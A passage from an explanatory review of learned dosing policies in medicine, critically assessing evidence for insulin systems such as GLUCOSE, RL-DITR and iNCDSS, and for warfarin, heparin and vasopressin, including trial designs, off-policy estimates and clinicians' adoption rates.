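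The paper also contains an example of the problem with insulin and meals. When Taku and colleagues broke down one glucose prediction by input, mealtime insulin had raised the prediction by 2.9 mg/dL.

### Insulin after heart surgery

The largest of the recent studies covers hospital patients, most of whom had no recorded diabetes. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) developed GLUCOSE, a system that recommends an insulin dose every hour for the first day after heart surgery. They trained it on 5,228 patients from MIMIC-IV, then tested it on another 920 and on 649 patients from a separate database that covers 208 American hospitals.

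GLUCOSE combines CQL with distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole spread of possible returns for each dose as well as their average. Suppose one dose always returns 0, while another returns 0.1 for 95% of patients and −1.9 for the other 5%. Both average 0, so they have the same ordinary Q-value, but the spread shows that the second dose sometimes does serious harm. Estimating the spread protects patients only if the policy gives bad outcomes extra weight when it chooses a dose, and Desman and colleagues don't describe a rule that does so.

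| Test patients | Clinicians' return | GLUCOSE's return, estimated by FQE |
|---|---|---|
| 920 from the original hospital | −1.29 | 0.0 |
| 649 from other hospitals | −1.02 | −0.63 |

The clinicians' returns come from patients' actual glucose readings, while GLUCOSE's are predictions, because no patient received its doses. The researchers trained 200 models and kept the one with the best result on the 920 test patients, which probably inflated the estimated gain of 1.29. In the other hospitals, the estimated gain was 0.39. That figure is more credible, but it comes from only 649 patients, about 12% of those otherwise eligible. The researchers excluded the other 4,838 because their records didn't show exactly how much of certain drugs they had received.

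The reward also affects the comparison because it is highest for glucose between 140 and 180. A reading of 110 scores −0.31, so clinicians who aimed lower lose points. GLUCOSE differed most from clinicians at readings near 140, where in the original hospital they gave an average of 5.9 units an hour and it recommended 1.8. The lower dose would reduce the risk of low glucose. But some of these patients may have been at 140 only because of the higher dose, and their glucose could have risen well above 180 on less insulin.

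Time in range was highest among patients whose doses matched GLUCOSE's recommendations. As with the AI Clinician, this could just be because clinicians' doses are more likely to match the recommendations when patients are easy to treat.

The researchers also asked two endocrinologists to choose hourly doses for 20 of the patients using the full record, including what happened afterward. In the original hospital, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.90 units, compared with 1.97 for the treating clinicians' doses. In the other hospitals, the average difference was 1.90 units for GLUCOSE and 2.24 for the clinicians. A difference of 1.90 units is large, given that the average hourly dose in the original hospital was 2.2 units. Two other specialists, who didn't know the source of each dosing plan, rated GLUCOSE's plans at least as highly as those of experienced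 clinicians. These results suggest that the doses are reasonable, though 20 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes.

An early study of long-acting insulin tested its learned policy only on agreement with doctors. Oroojeni Mohammad Javad, Agboola and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforcement Learning–Based Method for Management of Type 1 Diabetes*, trained the policy on the records of 87 patients. The policy recommended a dose range, such as 20 to 30 units, and the doctor's dose fell within that range in 53 of 60 test cases. A program that copied doctors without using any outcomes could do equally well on this test.

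### The main results side by side

The time-in-range figures in the table can't be used to rank the policies, because the patients, meals and glucose models differ. Where a cell has two figures, the second is the comparator's.

| Study | Setting and data | Method | Comparator | Time in range | Time below range | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson and colleagues | 30 virtual patients, 208 days each | TD3 with behaviour cloning | Tuned PID controller | 65.3%; 61.6% | 0.2%; 0.4% | Standard simulator |
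| Liu and colleagues | 3 virtual adults, 14 test days | Online learning with a forecast check | PID controller | 87.9%; 83.7% | 6.1%; 16.1% | Standard simulator |
| Deng and colleagues | 6 Ohio patients | Two conservative methods | Patients' own dosing | Higher for all six (80–180 mg/dL) | Lower | Models fitted to the same records |
| Khamesian and colleagues | 25 people with type 1 diabetes | CQL with behaviour cloning | Other learned policies | 85.5% | Described as low | Learned glucose predictor |
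| Taku and colleagues | 12 Ohio patients | Deep Q-learning | Glucose forecasting network | 64.1%; 62.1% | Not given | Simulation based on records |
| Desman and colleagues | 6,797 heart surgery patients | Distributional CQL | Treating clinicians | Not measured for the policy | Not measured for the policy | FQE and expert review |
| Oroojeni Mohammad Javad and colleagues | 147 patients with type 1 diabetes | Q-learning | Doctors' doses | Not measured | Not measured | Agreement with doctors |

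## What happened when learned policies set insulin doses for patients?

Researchers have tried very few learned insulin policies on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 offline studies, of which three included a prospective trial in humans. Only one of the three concerned a drug dose. The other two tested a controller for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease and a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery.

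The drug trial tested RL-DITR, the Shanghai insulin system, on 16 patients, with no control group. The same hospital led a randomised trial of an "AI-based" insulin system with 149 patients. This second trial very probably tested a program that doesn't use reinforcement learning, though it is easy to mistake for a larger test of RL-DITR.

### How RL-DITR plans a day of insulin

Wang and colleagues trained RL-DITR on the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes who received insulin in two Shanghai hospitals between 2013 and 2021. They left out patients on steroids or insulin pumps. The rest were in hospital to get their glucose under control and had no acute illness, so the man with pneumonia would not have been included.

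Training began with the patient model, which predicts glucose readings. Its day-ahead predictions for patients outside its training data were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL). The target range for readings before meals in the later trial was 5.6 to 7.8 mmol/L, only slightly wider than this error. A policy trained only on this model could easily learn to choose doses that look good only because the model's predictions are wrong.

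The policy's training therefore adds up three terms with equal weight. One of them is the sum, over the recorded doses, of

−R × log π(*a*|*s*)

where R is the return that followed the dose and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy would give it. Training makes this sum as small as possible, which raises the probability of doses with high returns. If the policy gives 24 units a probability of 0.2, a return of 2 adds 3.2 to the sum and a return of 0.5 adds 0.8, so the better outcome pulls the policy four times as hard. Another term does the same for doses that the policy tries on the patient model. The last is plain imitation, which pulls the policy towards the clinician's dose whatever the outcome. Two of the three terms thus rely on doses that clinicians gave, which helps explain why RL-DITR's doses are so close to theirs.

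The system plans the next day by working through the seven decision points in order. At each one, it tries several doses on the patient model, adds them to the plans it has so far, and keeps the ten plans with the highest predicted value. After the last decision point, it recommends the best plan.

Wang and colleagues describe a policy that learns by trial and error on the patient model. They evaluated one version of the system, 1.0, and describe no retraining on the patients it treated. Its recommendations changed from day to day because new readings came in, but the rule for turning readings into doses apparently stayed the same.

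### Three tests before the trial

Wang and colleagues first tested RL-DITR using records of 40 past patients from one of the hospitals that had supplied its training data. RL-DITR and 15 doctors chose insulin doses for two days of each patient's stay, and a panel of three specialists agreed on a reference dose.

| Who chose the dose | Average difference from the panel, in units |
|---|---|
| Doctors with 1–3 years of experience | 1.46 |
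| Doctors with 4–7 years | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Doctors with 8–20 years | 0.95 |

This is a respectable result, but it measures agreement with experts rather than patient outcomes. The panel also came from the other hospital that supplied the training records, so some of the agreement may reflect shared local habits.

The next test used patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Three experts compared RL-DITR's plan with the treating doctor's plan in 40 cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred RL-DITR's in 64.2% of comparisons, and in 65.8% when they repeated the exercise at least two weeks later. If each expert judged every case, those percentages are 77 and 79 of 120 judgements. However, the two kinds of plan scored about the same when the experts rated them separately for expected effectiveness and safety.

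The hospital then connected RL-DITR to its ordering system, and in May 2022 endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside. They found about 70% acceptable. At a second review, at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust. The doctors were apparently reviewing the same plans both times, so the increase reflects a change in their attitude, which is good only if the newly accepted plans were right.

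### Sixteen patients for five days

In the trial, which ran from June to October 2022, doctors used RL-DITR to adjust insulin for 16 patients for up to five days. They checked its recommendations twice a day and could reject any of them, but adopted 90.2%.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fingerstick glucose | 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) | 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
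| Time above 13.9 mmol/L (250 mg/dL) | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Patients' glucose fell substantially without a meaningful increase in episodes of low glucose. But most of them would have improved under any competent treatment, because they had poorly controlled diabetes when they entered a specialist ward, where they ate standard meals at fixed times and someone adjusted their insulin every day.

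To decide how many patients their trial of RL-DITR needed, Wang and colleagues used published data and earlier patients at the same hospital to estimate how much blood glucose falls when clinicians adjust insulin themselves. They estimated a fall of 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11. In the trial, it also fell by 2.5 mmol/L, from 11.1 to 8.6, so RL-DITR did about as well as they would have expected from doctors working without it.

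An earlier trial at the hospital makes it still harder to credit reinforcement learning with the improvement. In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) treated 23 similar patients for seven days with iNCDSS, a system that uses more conventional machine learning. Glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L, and time below range fell from 1.1% to 0.5%. Glucose fell more than it did with RL-DITR, but treatment also lasted two days longer. Neither trial had a control group, so nobody can rank the two systems from these numbers.

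### The randomised trial of iNCDSS

This group's best evidence is a randomised trial of iNCDSS at three Shanghai hospitals, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The trial assigned 75 patients to the system and 74 to senior endocrinologists with more than ten years of experience. In the iNCDSS group, doctors reviewed the recommended doses on their morning rounds. Treatment lasted five days. Every patient wore a glucose sensor, but the patients couldn't see its readings and the doctors didn't use them to choose doses.

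Time in range was 76.4% with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. After adjustment for hospital and earlier glucose control, the difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0.

This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is no more than slightly worse than the existing one. Ying and colleagues decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 6 points, or 86 minutes a day. The lower end of the interval is a loss of 2.7 points, or 39 minutes a day, so the system passed comfortably. The interval also includes zero, so the trial didn't show that iNCDSS was better. Glucose before breakfast was lower with the system (131 against 142 mg/dL, p = 0.04), but that was one of about a dozen secondary comparisons, so one such result could easily arise by chance.

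Matching senior specialists is a demanding standard, and a hospital without specialists might gain more from the policy. The trial couldn't test this, because all the patients were on endocrinology wards. Ying and colleagues also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections or planned surgery, and they note that the results don't cover steroid treatment or high glucose caused by acute illness. The man with pneumonia would probably not have qualified. The trial's design therefore largely excluded many of the dangers of moving a policy to new patients, such as poor kidney function and a course of dexamethasone.

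For patients on long-acting insulin alone, whose treatment most resembles his, time in range was 78.6% with iNCDSS and 65.0% with the doctors. The difference was not statistically significant, and the doctors' figure had a standard deviation of 40 points, which suggests a very small group.

A follow-up trial at the same hospital would include more typical hospital patients. The hospital plans to randomise 140 patients on general wards and was still recruiting in August 2025, according to the registry entry reproduced in DecenTrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*. The trial excludes anyone taking more than a small dose of steroids.

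### Why iNCDSS is probably not RL-DITR

The two systems come from the same hospital, several people worked on both, and both recommend insulin doses on the doctor's ordering screen. Ying and colleagues describe theirs only in general terms, as an AI system built on electronic health records. They refer readers to the study by Chen and colleagues for its development, rather than to the one on RL-DITR.

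Chen and colleagues built iNCDSS from the records of 3,275 patients. Their best model used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict insulin doses. Its predictions differed from the reference doses by 6.9% on average in patients held back for testing. The model appears to have been trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

The dates are also consistent with the randomised trial having used the XGBoost model rather than RL-DITR. The trial began on 1 October 2021, and the hospital didn't add RL-DITR to its ordering system until November. The trials also have separate registrations, and epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025) lists the number for iNCDSS. The developers could have replaced the XGBoost model before or during the trial, but Ying and colleagues don't mention replacing or retraining it, so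 this policy too was apparently fixed.

If so, the strongest trial of a learned insulin policy in hospital shows that imitation works well. A program that closely copies good doctors should produce results like theirs, and this one did. The trial provides no evidence that reinforcement learning adds anything, but it sets a standard that a system like RL-DITR would have to beat. Detecting a 3-point advantage over iNCDSS with 80% probability would require a much larger trial, with about 960 patients, if time in range varied as much as it did here.

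### What zero severe events can rule out

No patient in either trial had severe low glucose, defined in both trials as a reading below about 40 mg/dL or an episode in which the patient needed someone else's help. This is only somewhat reassuring, because severe episodes are rare on any well-run ward.

If the true risk per patient is p, the chance that n patients all avoid the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

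p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 17% for the 16 patients treated with RL-DITR and 3.9% for the 75 treated with iNCDSS. If RL-DITR caused severe low glucose in one patient in six, a trial of this size would still have a 5% chance of recording no cases. No doctor believes that the risk is that high, but the system looks safe because of other evidence, such as the similarity of its doses to ordinary ones, rather than because no events occurred.

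| Patients without an event | Upper limit on the risk | Chance of seeing no event if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 85% |
| 75 | 3.9% | 47% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Counting doses instead of patients gives about the same upper limit on each patient's risk of a severe event. Doctors adopted 752 of iNCDSS's recommendations without a severe event, which gives an upper limit of 0.4% per dose. Each patient received about ten of these doses, so the limit per patient is about 4%.

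The endocrinologists' 74 patients had no severe episodes either, so the trial doesn't show which group had the lower risk of them. A trial would need about 4,600 patients to detect a rise in that risk from 1% to 2%.

Milder lows are more informative because every patient contributes to the measurement. Patients spent 3.3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL with iNCDSS and 3.1% with the doctors. The interval for the difference was −1.3 to 1.8 points, so iNCDSS is unlikely to add more than about 26 minutes a day in this range. This makes a large, general tendency to overdose improbable, but it doesn't rule out a rare, serious mistake in an unusual patient, which is the failure extrapolation error would produce.

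Both trials also treated patients for only five days, so they couldn't show whether the doses would still suit patients after discharge. Appetite and activity change once a patient leaves the hospital, and a dose that suits someone on hospital meals on day five may be too high at home in the second week.

### Why doctors adopted nearly every dose

Doctors adopted 752 of iNCDSS's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. In the earlier 23-patient trial, they accepted 97.8%. The high adoption rate strengthens the later trial in one way, because with only eight rejections, it tested the doses that the program chose. If doctors had rewritten half the doses, the results would have largely reflected their own decisions.

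The favourable reading, that the doctors examined each dose and found it reasonable, is quite believable. The program had learned to predict doses like theirs, and a typical difference of 7% is about 2 units on a daily total of 30, which few doctors would bother to change. Dosing was also fairly easy because the patients were stable and the trial had excluded the most complicated cases.

The doctors may instead have approved the doses out of habit. On a busy morning round, accepting a dose takes one click, while rejecting it means working out another. Doctors in the trial scored the system 4.2 out of 5 for saving time. If it saves time because they no longer work out the dose themselves, they are less likely to notice a wrong dose.

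RL-DITR's results lend this some support. In the test against the specialist panel, 81.4% of its doses moved in the same direction as the panel's and were within 20% of them, which leaves 18.6% that did not meet that standard. Yet doctors in the 16-patient trial rejected only 9.8% of its doses. Unless the system did better on these patients, the doctors must have accepted some doses that the panel would not have chosen. Many of those were probably fine, because two different doses can both be acceptable, and the doctors could see things about their patients that the panel couldn't.

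The difference is much larger when compared with the simulated intensive care unit, where doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At that rate, the doctors in the iNCDSS trial would have rejected about 220 recommendations, but they rejected eight. The gap is wide enough to suggest that the careful checking in the simulation may not predict well what happens on a ward, although a lower rate is natural on a diabetes ward because sepsis treatment is more disputed than insulin dosing and the doctors in the simulation knew they were testing an unproven system.

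A high adoption rate could mean that doctors agree with the recommended doses or that they accept them without much scrutiny. To tell which, a hospital could compare a sample of adopted doses with the choices of doctors who hadn't seen the recommendations. If the doses nearly always match, high adoption is harmless, but if those doctors often choose 20 units where their colleagues accepted 28, the review is a weak check on the recommendations. Describing each of the eight rejected recommendations would also help. For example, a dose rejected because the patient had stopped eating would be a sign that doctors were catching problems the records miss.

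### An app that adapts to each person

At least one other reinforcement learning system besides RL-DITR has influenced real insulin doses. In *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) tested an app on 15 adults with type 1 diabetes for 16 weeks. The study isn't among Frost and colleagues' three trials, probably because the app personalises doses for its users instead of learning a policy from hospital records.

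The app deals with fatty meals and exercise after meals, which standard formulas handle badly. A fatty meal raises glucose for longer and needs more insulin, while exercise after a meal reduces the amount needed. The size of both effects varies from person to person. According to the trial's registration, which Veeva's *A learning algorithm for MDI individuals with type 1 diabetes* reproduces, users enter their insulin, the carbohydrate and fat in the meal, their glucose and its trend, and any exercise they plan. The algorithm then adjusts its recommendations for background and mealtime insulin.

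| After the meal | Before | After personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Time below 70 mg/dL, high-fat meals | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, meals followed by exercise | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Area under the glucose curve, high-fat meals | 378 | 38 |
| Area under the glucose curve, meals followed by exercise | −395 | 132 |

The area measures how far glucose moves from its level at the start of the meal, and for how long. A negative value means glucose mostly fell. If the measurement covered five hours, −395 would be an average drop of about 24 mg/dL and 132 an average rise of about 8 mg/dL, so glucose after exercise went from falling to rising slightly.

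Results improved in both respects for both kinds of meal. This is encouraging because a system that just gave less insulin would have reduced lows but caused more highs after fatty meals. But this trial had no control group either, and people who spend 16 weeks recording the fat in their meals and planning their exercise may well learn to dose better without an algorithm. Jafar and colleagues call for randomised trials.

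The app's learning on patients is also much more limited than that of the offline-to-online systems tested on simulated robots. It adjusts doses only in particular situations, and its users inject the insulin themselves and can ignore a recommendation that looks wrong. Someone who eats two fatty meals a week would give it only about 32 examples in 16 weeks. It can work with so few only if it has very little to learn, which probably also makes it safer.

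*Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes such methods as "emerging research tools" rather than part of routine care.

### Trials of other insulin algorithms

Several other insulin algorithms have been tested in randomised trials, and press coverage tends to call all of them AI. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) found seven such trials published between 2020 and 2025. One was the iNCDSS trial, and the table shows the other six. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for the comparator.

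| System | How it sets the dose | Comparator | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDANET | Small neural network that copies a predictive controller | Patients' usual pumps | Mean glucose 161; 168 mg/dL |
| NAP | Neural network that copies a predictive controller | The original controller | Time in range 86.1%; 87.3% |
| Exercise-aware controller | Predictive control with smartwatch data | Controller with preset cuts for exercise | Time below range 1.3%; 2.5% (not significant) |
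| ABC4D | Doses from similar past meals | Standard dose calculator | Change in time in range +0.1; +1.9 points (not significant) |
| PEPPER | Doses from similar past meals | Standard dose calculator | Time in range 62.5%; 58.4% (not significant) |
| Voice assistant | Titration rules approved by clinicians | Usual care | Glucose goal reached by 81%; 25% |

Rodrigues and colleagues don't describe any of the seven as reinforcement learning. AIDANET and NAP look the most like it because a neural network sets the dose. But each network learned to reproduce the output of an existing controller, which forecasts glucose with a mathematical model of the body and picks the insulin rate with the best forecast. NAP trained on about 4.5 million simulated days of that controller's decisions, and its doses differed from the controller's by only 0.031 units an hour on average, so good results in patients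 would be due to the original controller. The network calculates a dose about six times faster, which matters in a small device.

ABC4D and PEPPER look up earlier meals in similar circumstances and adjust the dose based on how those turned out. Neither clearly beat an ordinary calculator. One reason for ABC4D's result may be that patients didn't trust it. They accepted 78.7% of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% of the standard calculator's, so the trial partly tested their own judgement. They behaved quite differently from the doctors in Shanghai. These patients had lived with diabetes for about 15 years and probably had firm views about their doses.

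The voice assistant had the most striking result of the seven, and it used no learned policy. People with type 2 diabetes told an Amazon Alexa device their fasting glucose, and it replied with a dose based on rules that their clinicians had approved. Half of them reached a suitable dose within 15 days, while most patients in usual care had not done so after 56, probably because the assistant adjusted the dose 7.3 times on average and the clinics only 1.6 times. The trial was small, and patients reported their own readings, but the size of the effect suggests that much of the benefit of automated titration comes from adjusting the dose regularly. A reinforcement learning system could therefore show a large gain over a busy clinic that rarely adjusts doses, even if a printed dosing table would have produced the same gain.

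HospiMedica's *CGM-Based Algorithm Enhances Insulin Dose Adjustment in Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) reports a randomised trial from the University of Virginia in which an algorithm that uses sensor readings to guide weekly insulin changes gave patients more time in the target glucose range than self-adjustment did. It is unclear whether the algorithm uses reinforcement learning, so the result isn't evidence for reinforcement learning. Patients who adjust their own insulin are also much easier to outperform than senior endocrinologists.

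*A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used the tougher comparison, randomising 119 adults with type 2 diabetes in Beijing to mealtime doses from an algorithm supervised by a doctor or from doctors alone. Median time in range was 72.4% with the algorithm and 71.2% with doctors alone, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference was −6.0 percentage points. That met the trial's limit of −7.5 but would have been borderline under the Shanghai trial's limit of −6. "Learning-based control" is a broad term from control engineering, and the trial's summary doesn't describe the method as reinforcement learning.

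One randomised trial isolates the contribution of reinforcement learning. The University of Virginia used reinforcement learning to train an addition to AIDANET that gives mealtime insulin without the user announcing the meal. Simulations helped to get the FDA's approval for a trial. *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, a registry entry on Tundra Space, describes a crossover study in which 16 adults use AIDANET with and without the feature, in a hotel and at home. Because everything else stays the same, any difference in glucose should come from the learned part. The entry listed the trial as recruiting in May 2025, with completion planned for that July, and it is unclear whether the results have been published. Even if none of the 16 participants came to harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 17%, the same as in the RL-DITR trial.

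## What is the evidence for drugs other than insulin?

Most of the evidence for drugs other than insulin comes from past patient records. The most prominent study linked a learned rule for starting vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, to fewer deaths from septic shock. The largest study of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, found that a learned policy did about as well as a short list of dosing rules.

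### Which drugs are easiest to learn?

A dosing policy is easier to learn if staff agree on the target, have given different doses to similar patients, and can measure a dose's effect soon after giving it and undo a mistake.

| Drug | When the effect shows | Target | Past dosing | Undoing an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heparin | 4–6 hours | Clotting time of 60–100 seconds | Guidelines differ on starting dose and rate | Wears off in hours, but a bleed can do lasting harm |
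| Warfarin | Days | INR (a clotting measure) of 2–3 | Varies widely between doctors | Takes days |
| Vasopressin | Minutes for blood pressure, days for survival | No agreed point at which to start | 20% to 48% of patients, depending on the dataset | Easy to stop, but lost time can be fatal |
| Dexmedetomidine (sedative) | Minutes for sedation, days for delirium | Light sedation without delirium | No clear guideline on dose | Wears off in hours |
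| Loop diuretics | Hours for fluid, days for survival | No single number | Doctors disagree on when to start and stop | Fluid is replaceable, kidney damage may not be |
| Potassium | Hours | Normal blood level | Many doses at normal levels | Too much, too fast can stop the heart |
| Chemotherapy | Weeks | Smaller tumour, tolerable side effects | Often follows set regimens | Some damage is permanent |

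By these measures, heparin and potassium are among the easiest drugs to dose with reinforcement learning, and chemotherapy is the hardest. But a clear target that responds quickly also makes it easier to write a good dosing rule by hand, so reinforcement learning may offer the least improvement for the easiest drugs.

### Heparin, an early test

Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016), in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, were among the first to use deep reinforcement learning to find a dosing policy in intensive-care records. They studied heparin, which prevents clots but can cause bleeding, using data from MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III. Liu and colleagues report that the reward was high when a clotting-time test came back between 60 and 100 seconds. According to *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, staff usually repeat this test every four to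 six hours, so the program gets feedback on each dose quickly.

The evaluation was much weaker than the choice of drug. Nemati and colleagues found that patients' treatment had higher Q-values when clinicians had followed the policy more closely. Like Wanjari's measure for sepsis, this comparison is partly circular, because the policy picks the doses with the highest Q-values.

A later heparin study, also described by Liu and colleagues, examined how the gap between the policy's doses and the doctors' doses related to actual clotting and bleeding complications. This is a better test, though patients who are hard to dose may have both unusual doses and more complications.

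*Clinical decision making under uncertainty* reduces the problem to one decision, the starting dose, and scores it by the clotting test six hours later. This keeps errors from building up, but the program doesn't learn how to adjust the dose afterwards.

### Warfarin and a short list of rules

Warfarin has a clear target too. Doctors measure the INR, or international normalised ratio, which rises as blood clots more slowly. Most patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, should have an INR between 2 and 3.

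*Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) trained a batch-constrained policy on 22,502 patients from the warfarin groups of three large trials of newer drugs, and tested it on 5,730 from the warfarin group of a fourth. The trials had recorded doses and INRs carefully, and doctors had responded to the same reading in very different ways. When the INR was below 1.5, they left the dose unchanged in 32% of cases and raised it by more than 20% in 36%.

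Visits came at irregular intervals, so the researchers used a semi-Markov model. They drew a straight line between consecutive INR readings and gave a reward of 1 for each day in range. If a patient's INR is 1.6 at one visit and 2.4 eight days later, the line crosses 2.0, the bottom of the range, on day four, and the rewards start then. This gives the program far more feedback than a single reward for avoiding a stroke, although the true INR may not have followed the line.

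The researchers compared the policy with a published set of rules that changes the dose by 10% or 15% when the INR is out of range. For example, the rules would raise the dose from 35 mg to 38.5 mg a week for a patient with an INR of 1.7. Since nobody had received the policy's doses, the researchers tested, for each method, whether clinics whose dosing was closer to it had better results.

| For each 10% more agreement with the method | Learned policy | Simple rules |
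|---|---|---|
| Time in the INR range, in percentage points | +6.8 | +6.1 |
| Risk of stroke, other artery-blocking clot or major bleeding | −11% | −10% |

Petch and colleagues acknowledge that their policy improves only slightly on the simple rules. It also recommended a dose change of more than 20% in 63% of cases with an INR below 1.5, while the rules never changed a dose by more than 15%. A hospital would need a good reason to prefer a neural network's larger changes when rules that staff can check do about as well.

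A second version of the policy also used age, weight, other drugs and similar facts, but did slightly worse. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that reinforcement learning will tailor doses to each patient. The researchers suspect that the program learned chance patterns that didn't hold in the fourth trial.

Clinics that dose warfarin well may also provide better care in general. To check this, Petch and colleagues looked at patients in the same clinics who took dabigatran, a newer drug that doesn't need INR-based dosing. Closer agreement with the policy was not clearly linked to these patients' outcomes (a 4% lower risk, with a 95% interval from 10% lower to 2% higher). This is some evidence against better general care as the explanation, but the difference between the 11% and 4% reductions could easily be chance (p is about 0.2), so better care might still explain part of the warfarin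 result.

*Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose* reports a much larger gain in a Chinese study of 10,408 patients who had heart valve surgery. The study rated 80.8% of test patients as "excellent responders" under reinforcement learning, compared with 41.6% under clinicians. Excellent responders had an INR of 1.8 to 2.5 when they left hospital and never exceeded 3.0 after the operation. The first figure is only an estimate because the study used past records.

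### When to start vasopressin

Septic shock is dangerously low blood pressure caused by an infection. Doctors usually treat it with norepinephrine first and can then add vasopressin, but the best time to add it is uncertain. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained OVISS, a policy for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. It doesn't choose the dose or decide when to stop.

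Researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. This table compares the rule with practice in the 227 other hospitals.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
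| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median lactate at the start, mmol/L | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The number of patients treated changed far more than the timing, although news reports emphasised earlier treatment. In the Boston data, the rule even started vasopressin slightly later than clinicians did (a median of five hours instead of four).

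Using weighted importance sampling, the researchers estimated that the rule's total reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52). They then compared deaths according to whether care matched the rule in each hour. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, they found an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) when care matched the rule. About 41% of patients in the outside hospitals died. If the effect were real, matching the rule would lower that rate to about 36%, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients.

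### Why the vasopressin result remains uncertain

As with the AI Clinician, nobody received treatment because the policy recommended it. Patients whose care matched the policy may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for instance by draining an abscess. *ABC’S of AI* names antibiotics as another possible difference. A team that starts vasopressin promptly may also be quick to give antibiotics and drain abscesses, and the survival benefit attributed to vasopressin could come from those treatments instead.

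The study's E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both matching care and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. By the same formula, ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly have an effect that large.

The ventilation data also raise doubts, because the policy used ventilation as an input. According to the records, 57% of patients in the Pennsylvania hospitals were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 1% in Boston. This gap more likely reflects differences in record-keeping than differences in care.

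The result also depended on how the researchers set up the problem. It lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, and when they gave every part of the reward equal weight. It was also weaker with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, but that is less worrying because the lower factor gives very little weight to deaths that occur days later. With hourly steps, a death 100 hours later counts for 37% of its full penalty at 0.99 and 0.6% at 0.95.

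The OVISS rule did better than three simple alternatives, but those alternatives were weak. One started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, although guidelines suggest adding it at about 0.25 to 0.50, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. *ABC'S of AI* proposes a threshold of 0.25 as a fairer comparison. If that threshold did as well as the OVISS rule, hospitals could use it without any software.

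The researchers also tested a rule of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. They expected no effect, and found no significant link with deaths (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This makes it less likely that any early use of vasopressin would look beneficial in their analysis. It also does not support treating everyone early, although OVISS would treat nearly everyone.

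### Randomised trials of vasopressin

Randomised trials comparing vasopressin with other treatment have had less impressive results. *ABC'S of AI* cites a combined estimate of a 5% lower risk of death, with a 95% interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. The fall from 41% to 36% that OVISS implies is a relative reduction of about 12%, just inside that interval. Those trials tested the drug rather than its timing, so better timing could in principle have a larger effect.

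The most suggestive evidence comes from VASST, a trial of 778 patients described in *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. Vasopressin didn't reduce deaths overall, but among patients on lower doses of norepinephrine, 35.8% died within 90 days with vasopressin, compared with 46.1% without it. This fits the OVISS rule, which starts vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses. However, this is a subgroup result, and there was only weak evidence that vasopressin worked better in these patients than in others (p = 0.10).

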